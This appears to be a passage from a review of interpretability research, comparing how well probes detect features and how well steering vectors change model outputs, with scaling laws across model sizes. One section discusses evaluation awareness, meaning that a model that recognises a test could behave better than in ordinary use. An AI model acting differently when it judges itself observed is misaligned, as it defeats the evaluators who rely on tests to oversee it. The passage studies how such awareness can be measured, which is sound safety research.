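One latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". This helps explain why latents chosen by their activating text steer badly. The latent indicates that a word has just appeared, and later layers use this to predict what usually follows. Amplifying the latent therefore promotes the following word, which may have little to do with the concept in the latent's label. By contrast, a latent in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 promotes the word "hair", and at the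 right strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of the two Gemma models, high input scores were concentrated in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. The latents that scored highly on both often steered the model towards a neighbouring word instead of the intended one. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" produced sentences full of "lenses".

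Arad and colleagues then went back to the AxBench concepts for the larger Gemma model. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave average steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original benchmark's scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but their own rerun without any filter had already reached 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with that rerun, the filter improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose latent scored below 0.1, so the filter doesn't help anyone steer towards those concepts.

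Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined both kinds of evidence. They matched latents to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, discarded latents with low output scores, and chose a separate strength for each latent. Their SAEs came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench but scored below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches, so this result too applies only to concepts for which a good latent exists.

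Much of the appeal of SAEs is that people can understand their latents, so it would help if the most understandable latents also steered best. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a latent's inputs, by having a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

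The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or negative among the densest, although each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also proposed a selection rule that favours latents which, when amplified, cause a large change in either direction in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. In the smaller Gemma model, this rule raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score raised it to 0.233. The advantage over the output score was similar in a Qwen model but only 13% in the larger Gemma. Some of the advantage may come from the procedure, which tried several groups of latents and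 kept the group that steered best.

After this selection, interpretability had a correlation of only −0.07 with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, but this does not measure how well the SAEs steered afterwards. An SAE that starts with a low steering score has more room for a large percentage gain, and the less interpretable SAEs tended to start low. The correlation with gains could therefore be zero even if the more interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection. Interpretability is a weak guide to steering, but it is too early to say that it is useless among the best latents.

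Latents with sensible labels can still be hard to use. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic steering with SAEs for Llama 3.1, but found it sensitive to layer, strength and context. They also had trouble telling apart latents on similar themes.

### The best layer for a probe and the best layer for a push

Anyone who steers has to choose a layer as well as a direction, and a common shortcut is to take the layer where a probe does best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested the shortcut on emotions such as joy and anger in three models that accept text, audio and images. They measured probe accuracy and steering effect at every layer, numbering the layers from zero:

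| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best layer for probing and the best layer for steering are 7 to 10 layers apart. The researchers had decided in advance to count either a gap of at least five layers or a correlation below 0.30 between probing and steering performance across layers as a dissociation. All three models met the first criterion, but none met the second. Steering therefore tends to work in layers where probes do well, and the shortcut of choosing a steering layer by probe performance goes wrong mainly because it picks the single layer where probes do best.

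In the Qwen model, the reason is that layer 27 is the last one, so no later layer can process the added vector before the model chooses a word. The name of the target emotion typically enters the 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23, by which point the choice of words is largely settled. The probe already reaches 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, which is the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer with nearly maximal probe accuracy would therefore have worked well in Qwen, but it would have failed in MiniCPM, where the probe peaks nine layers before the best layer for steering.

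Wang, Dang and colleagues' most striking result is that steering in the right place was 26 times as strong, but this figure compares pushes at four middle layers with a single push at layer 27. The four pushes raised the rated probability of joy by 0.549, and the single push raised it by 0.021. A single push at layer 18 raised it by 0.152, about seven times as much as the push at layer 27. Even that ratio is unstable because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero.

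AxBench contains a milder version of the same result. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference in means detected concepts about equally well at layers 10 and 20, with AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.946, but its steering score was 0.297 at layer 10 and only 0.178 at layer 20.

Wang, Dang and colleagues suggest steering in the middle to late layers instead of using the shortcut. In all three networks, the best layer for steering was 48–74% of the way through, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29 to 100%. However, this evidence comes from only three models, and steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers in or near the 48–74% range had no detectable effect.

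### Detecting wrong answers without correcting them

Steering can also fail because a single vector cannot produce the desired change. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. They then took the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers and added it at the probe's best layer, just before the model began its answer, using three strengths in each direction. Steering corrected none of the models' combined total of about 2,400 wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction.

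Steering corrected no wrong answers, but the detector was poor. Its best AUROC for each model was between 0.58 and 0.73, and in every model with at least 410 million parameters, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better. A direction that barely separates right answers from wrong ones was unlikely to work well for steering. The intervention also changed only one layer at one position. Even a random disturbance should occasionally correct a wrong answer, so a score of exactly zero throughout suggests that the interventions may hardly have changed the output.

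Correcting an answer is also much harder than changing its tone. Roy and colleagues added the same vector for every question, but each question has its own right answer. If the model never learned a fact, steering it towards truth in general can't supply that fact. A model can refuse a question without knowing the answer, which may be why Galeone and colleagues had some success getting Gemma to refuse questions about invented things.

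Roy and colleagues' measurements don't support their conclusion that models below about 400 million parameters contain no reliable signal of error. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, had a best AUROC of 0.677, slightly above the two largest models (0.660 and 0.671). Only the model with 160 million parameters came close to chance, at 0.583.

### Which features allow both

Steering works well for many features that are also easy to detect, such as the language in which a model writes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a single direction reliably changed the output language across model families, sizes and language pairs. The best layer varied from case to case. Removing the direction didn't completely erase the model's representation of the language, so the direction is useful for steering but doesn't contain all of the information. Refusal is another commonly cited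 feature that can be both detected and steered with one direction.

Results for style are more mixed. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for 36 writing traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tuned the layer and strength for each trait while requiring coherent output. In both models, the ten most steerable traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone, while the ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplay format and the third person. The researchers attribute this to steering being better suited to traits that models commonly produce and that affect a response as a whole. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but steering applies the same push to every token. The explanation doesn't fit every case, since rhetorical questions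 and words in capitals also steered well. Success also depended on the task, and many vectors had weaker effects when the model had to write summaries or emails.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict which behaviours can be steered. The study tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each difference-in-means vector came from 250 pairs of answers. Steering raised the odds of the intended answer on average, but lowered them on about a third of individual questions, a share that ranged from 3 to 50% depending on the behaviour.

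Braun found that steering worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Separation is the distance between the two groups' means after projection onto the vector, divided by their spread. Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way when the examples formed two distinct clusters, but it was unreliable when the clusters overlapped. Detection can therefore help predict how well steering will work, at least when the detector is the steering vector itself.

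A separately trained classifier reveals less about how well steering works. Logistic regression separated the two classes with little overlap even for behaviours that were steered poorly, so its AUROC would have been high in either case. The gap between the clusters was still narrower for those behaviours, so the margin provides useful information even when the AUROC no longer distinguishes them.

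Steering also worked better for behaviours where the difference between the positive and negative activations pointed in a similar direction from one pair of examples to the next. For the others, the differences were scattered and largely cancelled out in the average. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, which produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but much the same behaviours remained easy or hard to steer. How well a behaviour steers therefore seems to depend more on how the model represents it than on how the researcher builds the vector. However, Braun measured only the odds between two fixed answers, and steering may work less well on free text.

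Separation helps predict which behaviours can be steered, but is a poor way to choose between directions for a single behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicting instructions, such as a demand for JSON and a demand for plain text, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The direction that best separated the two sides steered weakly and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, steered the model effectively. An automatic checker also counted some successes for one setting of another probe, even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

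The best candidates for both detection and steering are therefore features such as output language, formatting and tone, because nearly the same shift works for every prompt and the model can already produce either version fluently. Factual accuracy is a poor candidate because each question requires a different change. Most concepts probably lie in between, as ReFT-r1's moderate steering scores suggest. For those, a researcher has to train or select the direction by its effect on the output.

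## How detection changes with model size

Probes usually improve as models grow, and for some features the improvement is regular enough to predict. The best evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who used between 32 and a million labels to train probes on 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. All 20 are base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

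### Why public datasets hide the trend

Most publicly available safety datasets are too easy to show how detection changes with model size. Wu and Wei tried 26 of them. On the 14 where they could also score a classifier that only counts words, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With 32 labels, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.90 on half of those 14. Larger models have little room to do better, so a graph of AUROC against size looks flat. Other datasets run out of labels while the probe is still improving.

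They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, like the two statements about a man's military service. One dataset consists of true and false statements. In another, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, which may be true or false. In a third, a text either breaks a given policy or doesn't. The other three pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones. The requests appear on their own in one dataset, inside jailbreaks (text written to make a model comply) in another, and inside data that an agent reads, such as an email, in the last. In one pair, the harmful request is for a printer that can make passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one is for a printer that can make passable stage money.

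The wording of some statements still gives clues to whether they are true. A classifier that saw only the words reached 0.85 on statements about people's given names, presumably because the true name often resembles the full name in the same sentence. But these statements are only one of 37 kinds in the truth dataset.

### The size law

With a million labels, the probe error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. When both axes are logarithmic, the seven models lie close to a straight line, which means that the error follows a power law:

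E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 is the predicted error at 1 billion, and α = 0.22 sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, whatever the starting size. Solving for N gives the size needed for a given error:

N = (A/E)^(1/α)

An error of 0.10 requires about 6 billion parameters (1.5^4.5), and an error of 0.05 requires about 150 billion (3^4.5). Halving the error therefore takes roughly 25 times as many parameters.

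The figure of 150 billion, twice the size of the largest model measured, is based on the assumption that the error can keep falling towards zero, which is false if some of the labels are wrong. Wu and Wei found no sign of a lower limit within their range, but a limit of 0.02, for example, would be hard to see while errors are still above 0.05.

The figure of 6 billion is approximate. The law predicted that the 7-billion-parameter model would reach an error of 0.10, but the model did not, even with a million labels. The smallest model that did had 14 billion parameters. However, across six tasks, seven model sizes and two target errors, the law correctly predicted whether a model could reach the target in 80 of 84 cases.

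Part of the improvement probably comes from larger models knowing more facts, since no probe can tell whether a man served in the army if the model never learned it. The dataset on agreement with false claims partly tests this. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which a chat model with half a billion parameters accepted the true version and rejected the false one, so larger models should know them too. The error on this dataset fell faster, by 25% per doubling instead of 14%, which suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. But many of these facts may have passed the filter through lucky guesses, since only about one pair in eight passed and a model answering at random would pass one in four.

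### The label law

A probe with few labels does much worse than the size law predicts. Wu and Wei describe how it catches up with a second formula, in which D is the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, or chance. As the number of labels D grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the error approaches the floor E(N). The error is halfway between chance and the floor when D√N equals B, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach that point. B is about 3,400 for truth probes on Qwen2.5.

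The counts of 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest come from fitting each model separately. The formula with a single B gives about 4,900 and 400, so it understates the difference. The counts also don't fall steadily with size. The model with 7 billion parameters needed about 2,100 labels to get halfway, more than twice as many as the one with 3 billion. The square root is also a rough average, since the exponent of N ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families when Wu and Wei let it vary.

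The formula can noticeably underestimate the error. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it predicts an error of 0.14 with 10,000 labels, but the probe needed about 16,000 labels before its measured error fell to 0.15.

All these figures are for a probe that reads every layer at every token. A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, needs about 1,800 labels to get halfway to its own floor in the smallest model but only 15 in the largest. It does better than the bigger probe when labels are scarce but worse when they are plentiful. With a million labels, the bigger probe's advantage is 0.08 AUROC in the smallest model but less than 0.005 in the two largest. Larger models therefore seem to make the information easier to reach as well as more accurate, since one layer at one token contains almost everything the bigger probe can use.

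### How much the slope varies and how well it predicts

The error fell with size in every family on every task, but at very different rates. For truth, the fitted slopes are:

| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error after doubling the size | Growth in size needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | × 0.76 | about 6 times |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | × 0.79 | about 8 times |
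| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | × 0.86 | about 25 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | × 0.89 | about 50 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | × 0.93 | about 800 times |

The estimates in the last two rows are unreliable because those families cover a narrow range of sizes. Wu and Wei tested the effect of a narrow range by refitting the law to parts of the Qwen2.5 family. Using only two neighbouring sizes gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, and the negative value means that the larger model was slightly worse. The estimate stabilised only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are harder to explain this way, since they fall outside the values Qwen2.5 produced over similar size ranges. Detection therefore depends on more than parameter count, and a slope from one family is a poor guide to another.

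Within a model family, the size law predicts error well. Wu and Wei fitted it to the smaller models and predicted the error of the next larger one. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Neighbouring models have similar errors, so assuming no change also gives fairly close predictions, but the law was more accurate. Its predictions were within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, against 49% for assuming no change. In a harder test, Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the errors of the two largest, which are at least ten times the size. The law's predictions were within 0.02 in 68% of cases, against 23% for assuming no change.

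Predictions for probes with fewer labels are less reliable. Over whole learning curves starting at 32 labels, only 47% of predictions for the next model came within 0.02. The predictions may still be accurate enough for planning. When Wu and Wei used the laws to decide whether more labels or a larger model was the cheaper way to reach a target error, they chose correctly in 33 of 45 cases.

The models people use have had more training than base models, which seems to help the probe. In the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the error on truth was 13 to 40% lower than in the base versions and fell with size at a similar rate. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Wu and Wei could compare two of these with ordinary models from the same family, and both behaved like ordinary models somewhat smaller than their total size.

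### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this ability also grows as a power law of model size, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer from 203 artificial pairs of prompts, scored each vector on 400 prompts from a different dataset, and kept each model's best layer.

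The evidence for this law is much weaker than Wu and Wei's. Of the four families in the main analysis, only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes, and its largest model did not fit the trend. The researchers left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, saying that Qwen might have seen benchmark data during training. They also plotted how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.3, which tends to rank tests and ordinary prompts the wrong way round, counts as much as one with 0.7. Picking the best layer on the test data also favours larger models, because they have more layers to pick from.

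In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied much the same method to 11 models, with more sizes per family, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
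|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

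As model size increases, the scores go up and down in Qwen but fall steadily in Gemma, and the highest score comes from a model with 1 billion parameters. With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so some of the variation in Qwen may be noise, but the fall in Gemma from 0.756 to 0.586 is too large to be noise. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the main reason for excluding Qwen. A single power law for all model families is therefore hard to defend.

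The probes may not measure evaluation awareness at all. For the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, Manek's probe works best on the input to the first layer, which consists of token embeddings that no layer has yet processed. Averaging a linear score over those embeddings amounts to a weighted word count, so Manek's suggestion that larger models recognise a test more abstractly, and therefore at an earlier layer, can't be right for this model. The probes may also be detecting format, since test prompts usually look like benchmark questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes trained to recognise tests stopped generalising when the prompt format changed.

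These results don't contradict Wu and Wei, who measured how low a probe's error can go with plenty of labels of the right kind. The evaluation-awareness studies measured how well a vector from 203 artificial pairs transfers to a different dataset. Researchers might still find that evaluation awareness is easier to detect in larger models if they used minimal pairs and many more labels.

Manek's last column also suggests that a model with a better probe score doesn't necessarily use the feature more. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe score but answers at chance, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Gemma 2 2B answers best, but three other models have better probe scores.

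### Features that level off

Some features become detectable at a modest size and then improve little. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model was about to recall a fact, such as the director of a film. They counted a fact as known if most words of the answer were among the model's 500 most likely next tokens, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. These are the test results for the Pythia family:

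| Parameters | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.551 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.842 | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.857 | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 |
| 12 billion | 0.846 | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 |

The probe's accuracy hardly changes with model size and is lowest in the largest model. The last column, the gain over guessing, rises steadily because larger models know more of the facts, which makes the two labels more equal in number and guessing less accurate. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that balance, is flat from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. Tamoyan and colleagues cite the rising gain as evidence that larger models represent their own knowledge better, but they conclude more cautiously that a model needs some minimum size, beyond which the signal doesn't grow in proportion.

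*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different feature, which of several items in a prompt goes with a given item. Probe accuracy was at or barely above chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but between 65 and 71% in all the models with at least 1 billion. With so few sizes, it is hard to tell a sudden threshold from a steep but smooth rise. Either way, this is better evidence for a minimum size than Roy and colleagues had for their minimum of 400 million parameters.

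The number of detectable features can also rise gradually with model size if individual features become detectable at different thresholds. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13% of the sets in a model with 14 million parameters and on 94% in one with 14 billion, and size was the best predictor of the success rate. Larger models may therefore have more detectable features, even if detection of many of them improves little once they have appeared.

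### When the data change

A probe trained on one kind of text often has to work on another. Size seems to help here too, but the evidence is thin. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to detect situations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The mean AUROC was 0.887 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 for a Gemma model with 27 billion and 0.916 for a Llama model with 70 billion. Between the two Llamas, the error fell by about 9% per doubling, within the range Wu and Wei found. However, two models are too few to establish a law, and these two belong to different releases.

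These averages include some weak results. On the mental health data, the probes for the largest model did worse than almost every language model used for comparison. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the scores substantially, so a shortage of relevant examples may matter more than model size.

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a high AUROC but caught only 43% of the dangerous conversations at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Wu and Wei found that their laws describe the share of missed cases at such strict thresholds about as well as they do the AUROC, so a developer could also use the laws to forecast this more practical figure.

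Small changes to a prompt can make a probe less accurate. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, Tamoyan and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.896 on prompts like those it was trained on. Putting the name of the film or person in quotation marks lowered this only slightly, to about 0.88. Adding other facts about the same film or person before the question lowered it to 0.771, and accuracy fell from 82% to 65%. The researchers did not repeat the test in larger models, so it remains unclear whether probes are more robust there.

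### Finding rare features without labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need the labels that the scaling laws depend on, but they tend to miss rare features. Researchers who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be to contain a latent for it.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains this with a simple model. Suppose feature i appears in a fraction pᵢ of inputs. Whenever it appears, the SAE incurs a loss of 1 if it has no latent for the feature and a smaller loss λ if it has one. Adding that latent reduces the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). An SAE with N latents therefore minimizes its loss by giving one to each of the N most common features, so it needs at least a thousand latents to represent the thousandth most common feature.

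The required dictionary size grows at a rate that depends on how quickly features become rare. If the r-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to r^(−s), a feature with frequency p needs a dictionary of size proportional to p^(−1/s). For s = 1.5, a feature that is 100 times rarer needs a dictionary about 22 times as large. As s approaches 1, this factor approaches 100.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a similar result under more general conditions. If the data are sufficiently well behaved, a dictionary too small for all the features still approximately recovers some of them, and enlarging it adds features in order of how common they are. A broad feature found by a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The theory predicts that the broad feature will return, alongside the narrow ones, if the dictionary grows further and the researcher chooses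 the sparsity well.

The order can still be very inefficient. When a feature forms a curve or surface, like the circle of weekdays, an SAE can keep improving its approximation of the shape by using more latents. If the feature is common enough, adding another latent for it can reduce the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It isn't known whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale.

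Neither theory includes the size of the language model. A larger model probably represents more features, so finding the rare ones would take a larger dictionary, even as labelled probes get better. For a rare but dangerous feature, such as a plan to deceive that appears once in a million conversations, collecting or writing examples may take much less work than enlarging the dictionary, but somebody has to suspect that the feature exists before they can do this.

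## How steering changes with model size

Steering has no size law like Wu and Wei's for probes. Some researchers report that steering weakens as models grow, others report that it strengthens, and one large comparison shows no detectable trend. The results conflict largely because researchers steered by different amounts, in different layers, and measured the effect in different ways. When the amounts are more comparable, steering works at every size tested up to 72 billion parameters, but the existing data can't rule out that its effect rises or falls moderately with size.

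### A decline in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusing harmful requests. Each question came with two possible answers. In one, a user asked for help stealing money, and the model could choose between declining and a reply that began to give tips. The steering vector was the difference in means between the refusing and the helpful answers, rescaled to the average length of the individual differences. The researchers added it at every token in one layer, repeated this for every layer, and fitted a curve to the peak effect in each model:

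y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

The fitted curve is weak evidence for a law. It has three adjustable constants and the researchers fitted it to three models, so no data are left to test its shape. Nearly all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters and therefore depends on a comparison of two models. If y is a change in probability, as in the researchers' plots, the curve also predicts an impossible effect, greater than 1, for any model with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters.

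Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a simpler explanation is that the vector was smaller relative to the residual stream in larger models. They set its length by the difference between activations for refusing and helping, and didn't scale it to the residual stream's norm. They suggest trying stronger vectors, or adding one vector at several layers, as future work.

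Ali and colleagues also studied only refusal, which may be an unusual behaviour. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it. They suggest that safety training had already brought these chat models close to maximum refusal, so steering could not increase it much further. If the models differed in how much further refusal could increase, that could produce a trend with size even if they respond equally well to steering.

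### A rise in Pythia and in newer models

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports the opposite trend in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study is mainly about predicting which concepts a researcher can steer, using a measure of how well a concept is aligned with the model's output. The measure relies on the logit lens, a technique that takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and converts it into word scores as if it were the final activation:

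scores = W·LayerNorm(h)

W is the matrix of unembeddings, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its output. Billa's measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the correct next word has the highest score. If the lens ranks the correct continent first on 41 of 100 prompts at a given layer, A_lin is 0.41 for that layer.

Unlike probe accuracy, A_lin requires no training and excludes information that the output layer can't yet read. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, a probe classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer. But A_lin was zero in the first 16 layers for all five main question types, and steering in early layers had no effect.

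To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The steering vector was the difference in means between prompts with the first answer and prompts with the second. Billa added it to prompts that called for the second answer and measured the steering effect as the rise in the probability of the first. In five models, the peak value of A_lin for each concept had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect. Some of this correlation is trivial, because concepts with an A_lin near zero can hardly be steered at all. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but at least 0.84 in the other three models.

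These are the results for the 23 sets that Billa could test in Pythia:

| Parameters | Mean A_lin | Concepts counted as steerable | Mean rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 |

Billa counted a concept as steerable if its A_lin exceeded 0.1, whether or not steering worked. By this measure, the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 as models get larger, then levels off. A_lin tends to rise when a model answers more questions correctly, so the count may largely reflect the larger models' greater knowledge.

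The last column, the actual test of steering, doesn't rise steadily. Billa notes that the mean effect grew about 3.4 times, from 0.011 to 0.037. But the model with 410 million parameters already reached 0.038, so all the growth happened between the two smallest models. After that, the effect fell and recovered. The table is good evidence that more concepts align with the output as Pythia grows, but not that larger models are easier to steer.

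Much the same concepts are steerable in small and large models. A_lin measured in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the steering effect in a Qwen model with 7 billion, and 0.85 with the effect in a Llama model with 8 billion. A researcher could therefore look for promising concepts in a small model before steering a large one.

Beaglehole and colleagues also report that larger models are easier to steer. Their study *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* extends their work on combining detectors from every layer to hundreds of concepts. In UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, they summarise the result as "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". This doesn't separate size from age, and newer models also differ in their training data and in how developers train them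 to follow instructions, either of which could make steering easier. An earlier version of the study scored steering in only two models of almost the same size, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so it couldn't have shown whether size made the difference.

Their method may also favour large models because it adds a vector at every layer, so a deeper network receives more of them. Ali and colleagues changed only one layer at a time. If a change at a single layer does have less effect in larger models, repeating it at every layer might prevent this. The two groups could then find opposite trends without either being wrong.

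### How measurement can create a trend

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that a simple procedure can make steerability appear to emerge with size. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their vector for Paris, for example, was the mean activation on sentences about Paris minus the mean activation on neutral sentences. They first added this vector with the same coefficient at the same relative depth in every model and measured how much the probability of the target's first token rose. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew with each increase in size.

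One problem is that the same coefficient produces different pushes in different models. Call the concept vector d and the residual stream h, and write ‖d‖ and ‖h‖ for their lengths. The ratio ‖d‖/‖h‖ varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across the Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore replaced the raw push with

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

where d̂ is d rescaled to length 1 and c is the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm.

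Suppose a small model has an activation h = (30, 40), which has length 50, and a steering vector d = (0, 6). Adding d moves the activation by 12% of its length. If a larger model has h = (120, 160), which has length 200, and d = (0, 54), adding d moves the activation by 27%. The relative change is more than twice as large, so the larger model may look easier to steer even if both models respond identically to equal relative changes. The correction uses the unit vector d̂, which is (0, 1) in both models, and scales it to a fraction c of the activation's length. With c = 0.2, the activations become (30, 50) and (120, 200), a change of 20% in each model.

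Raw strengths can differ by much more than this. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which uses steering to improve generated text in languages with little training data, the best raw strengths were 50 or 75 for Gemma 2 but 2 or 3 for Llama 3.1. The scale also depends on how the researcher builds the vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, in two small models, vectors from probes needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors to have comparable effects. If researchers compare methods at a single raw strength, one could look ineffective only because its vectors are too short.

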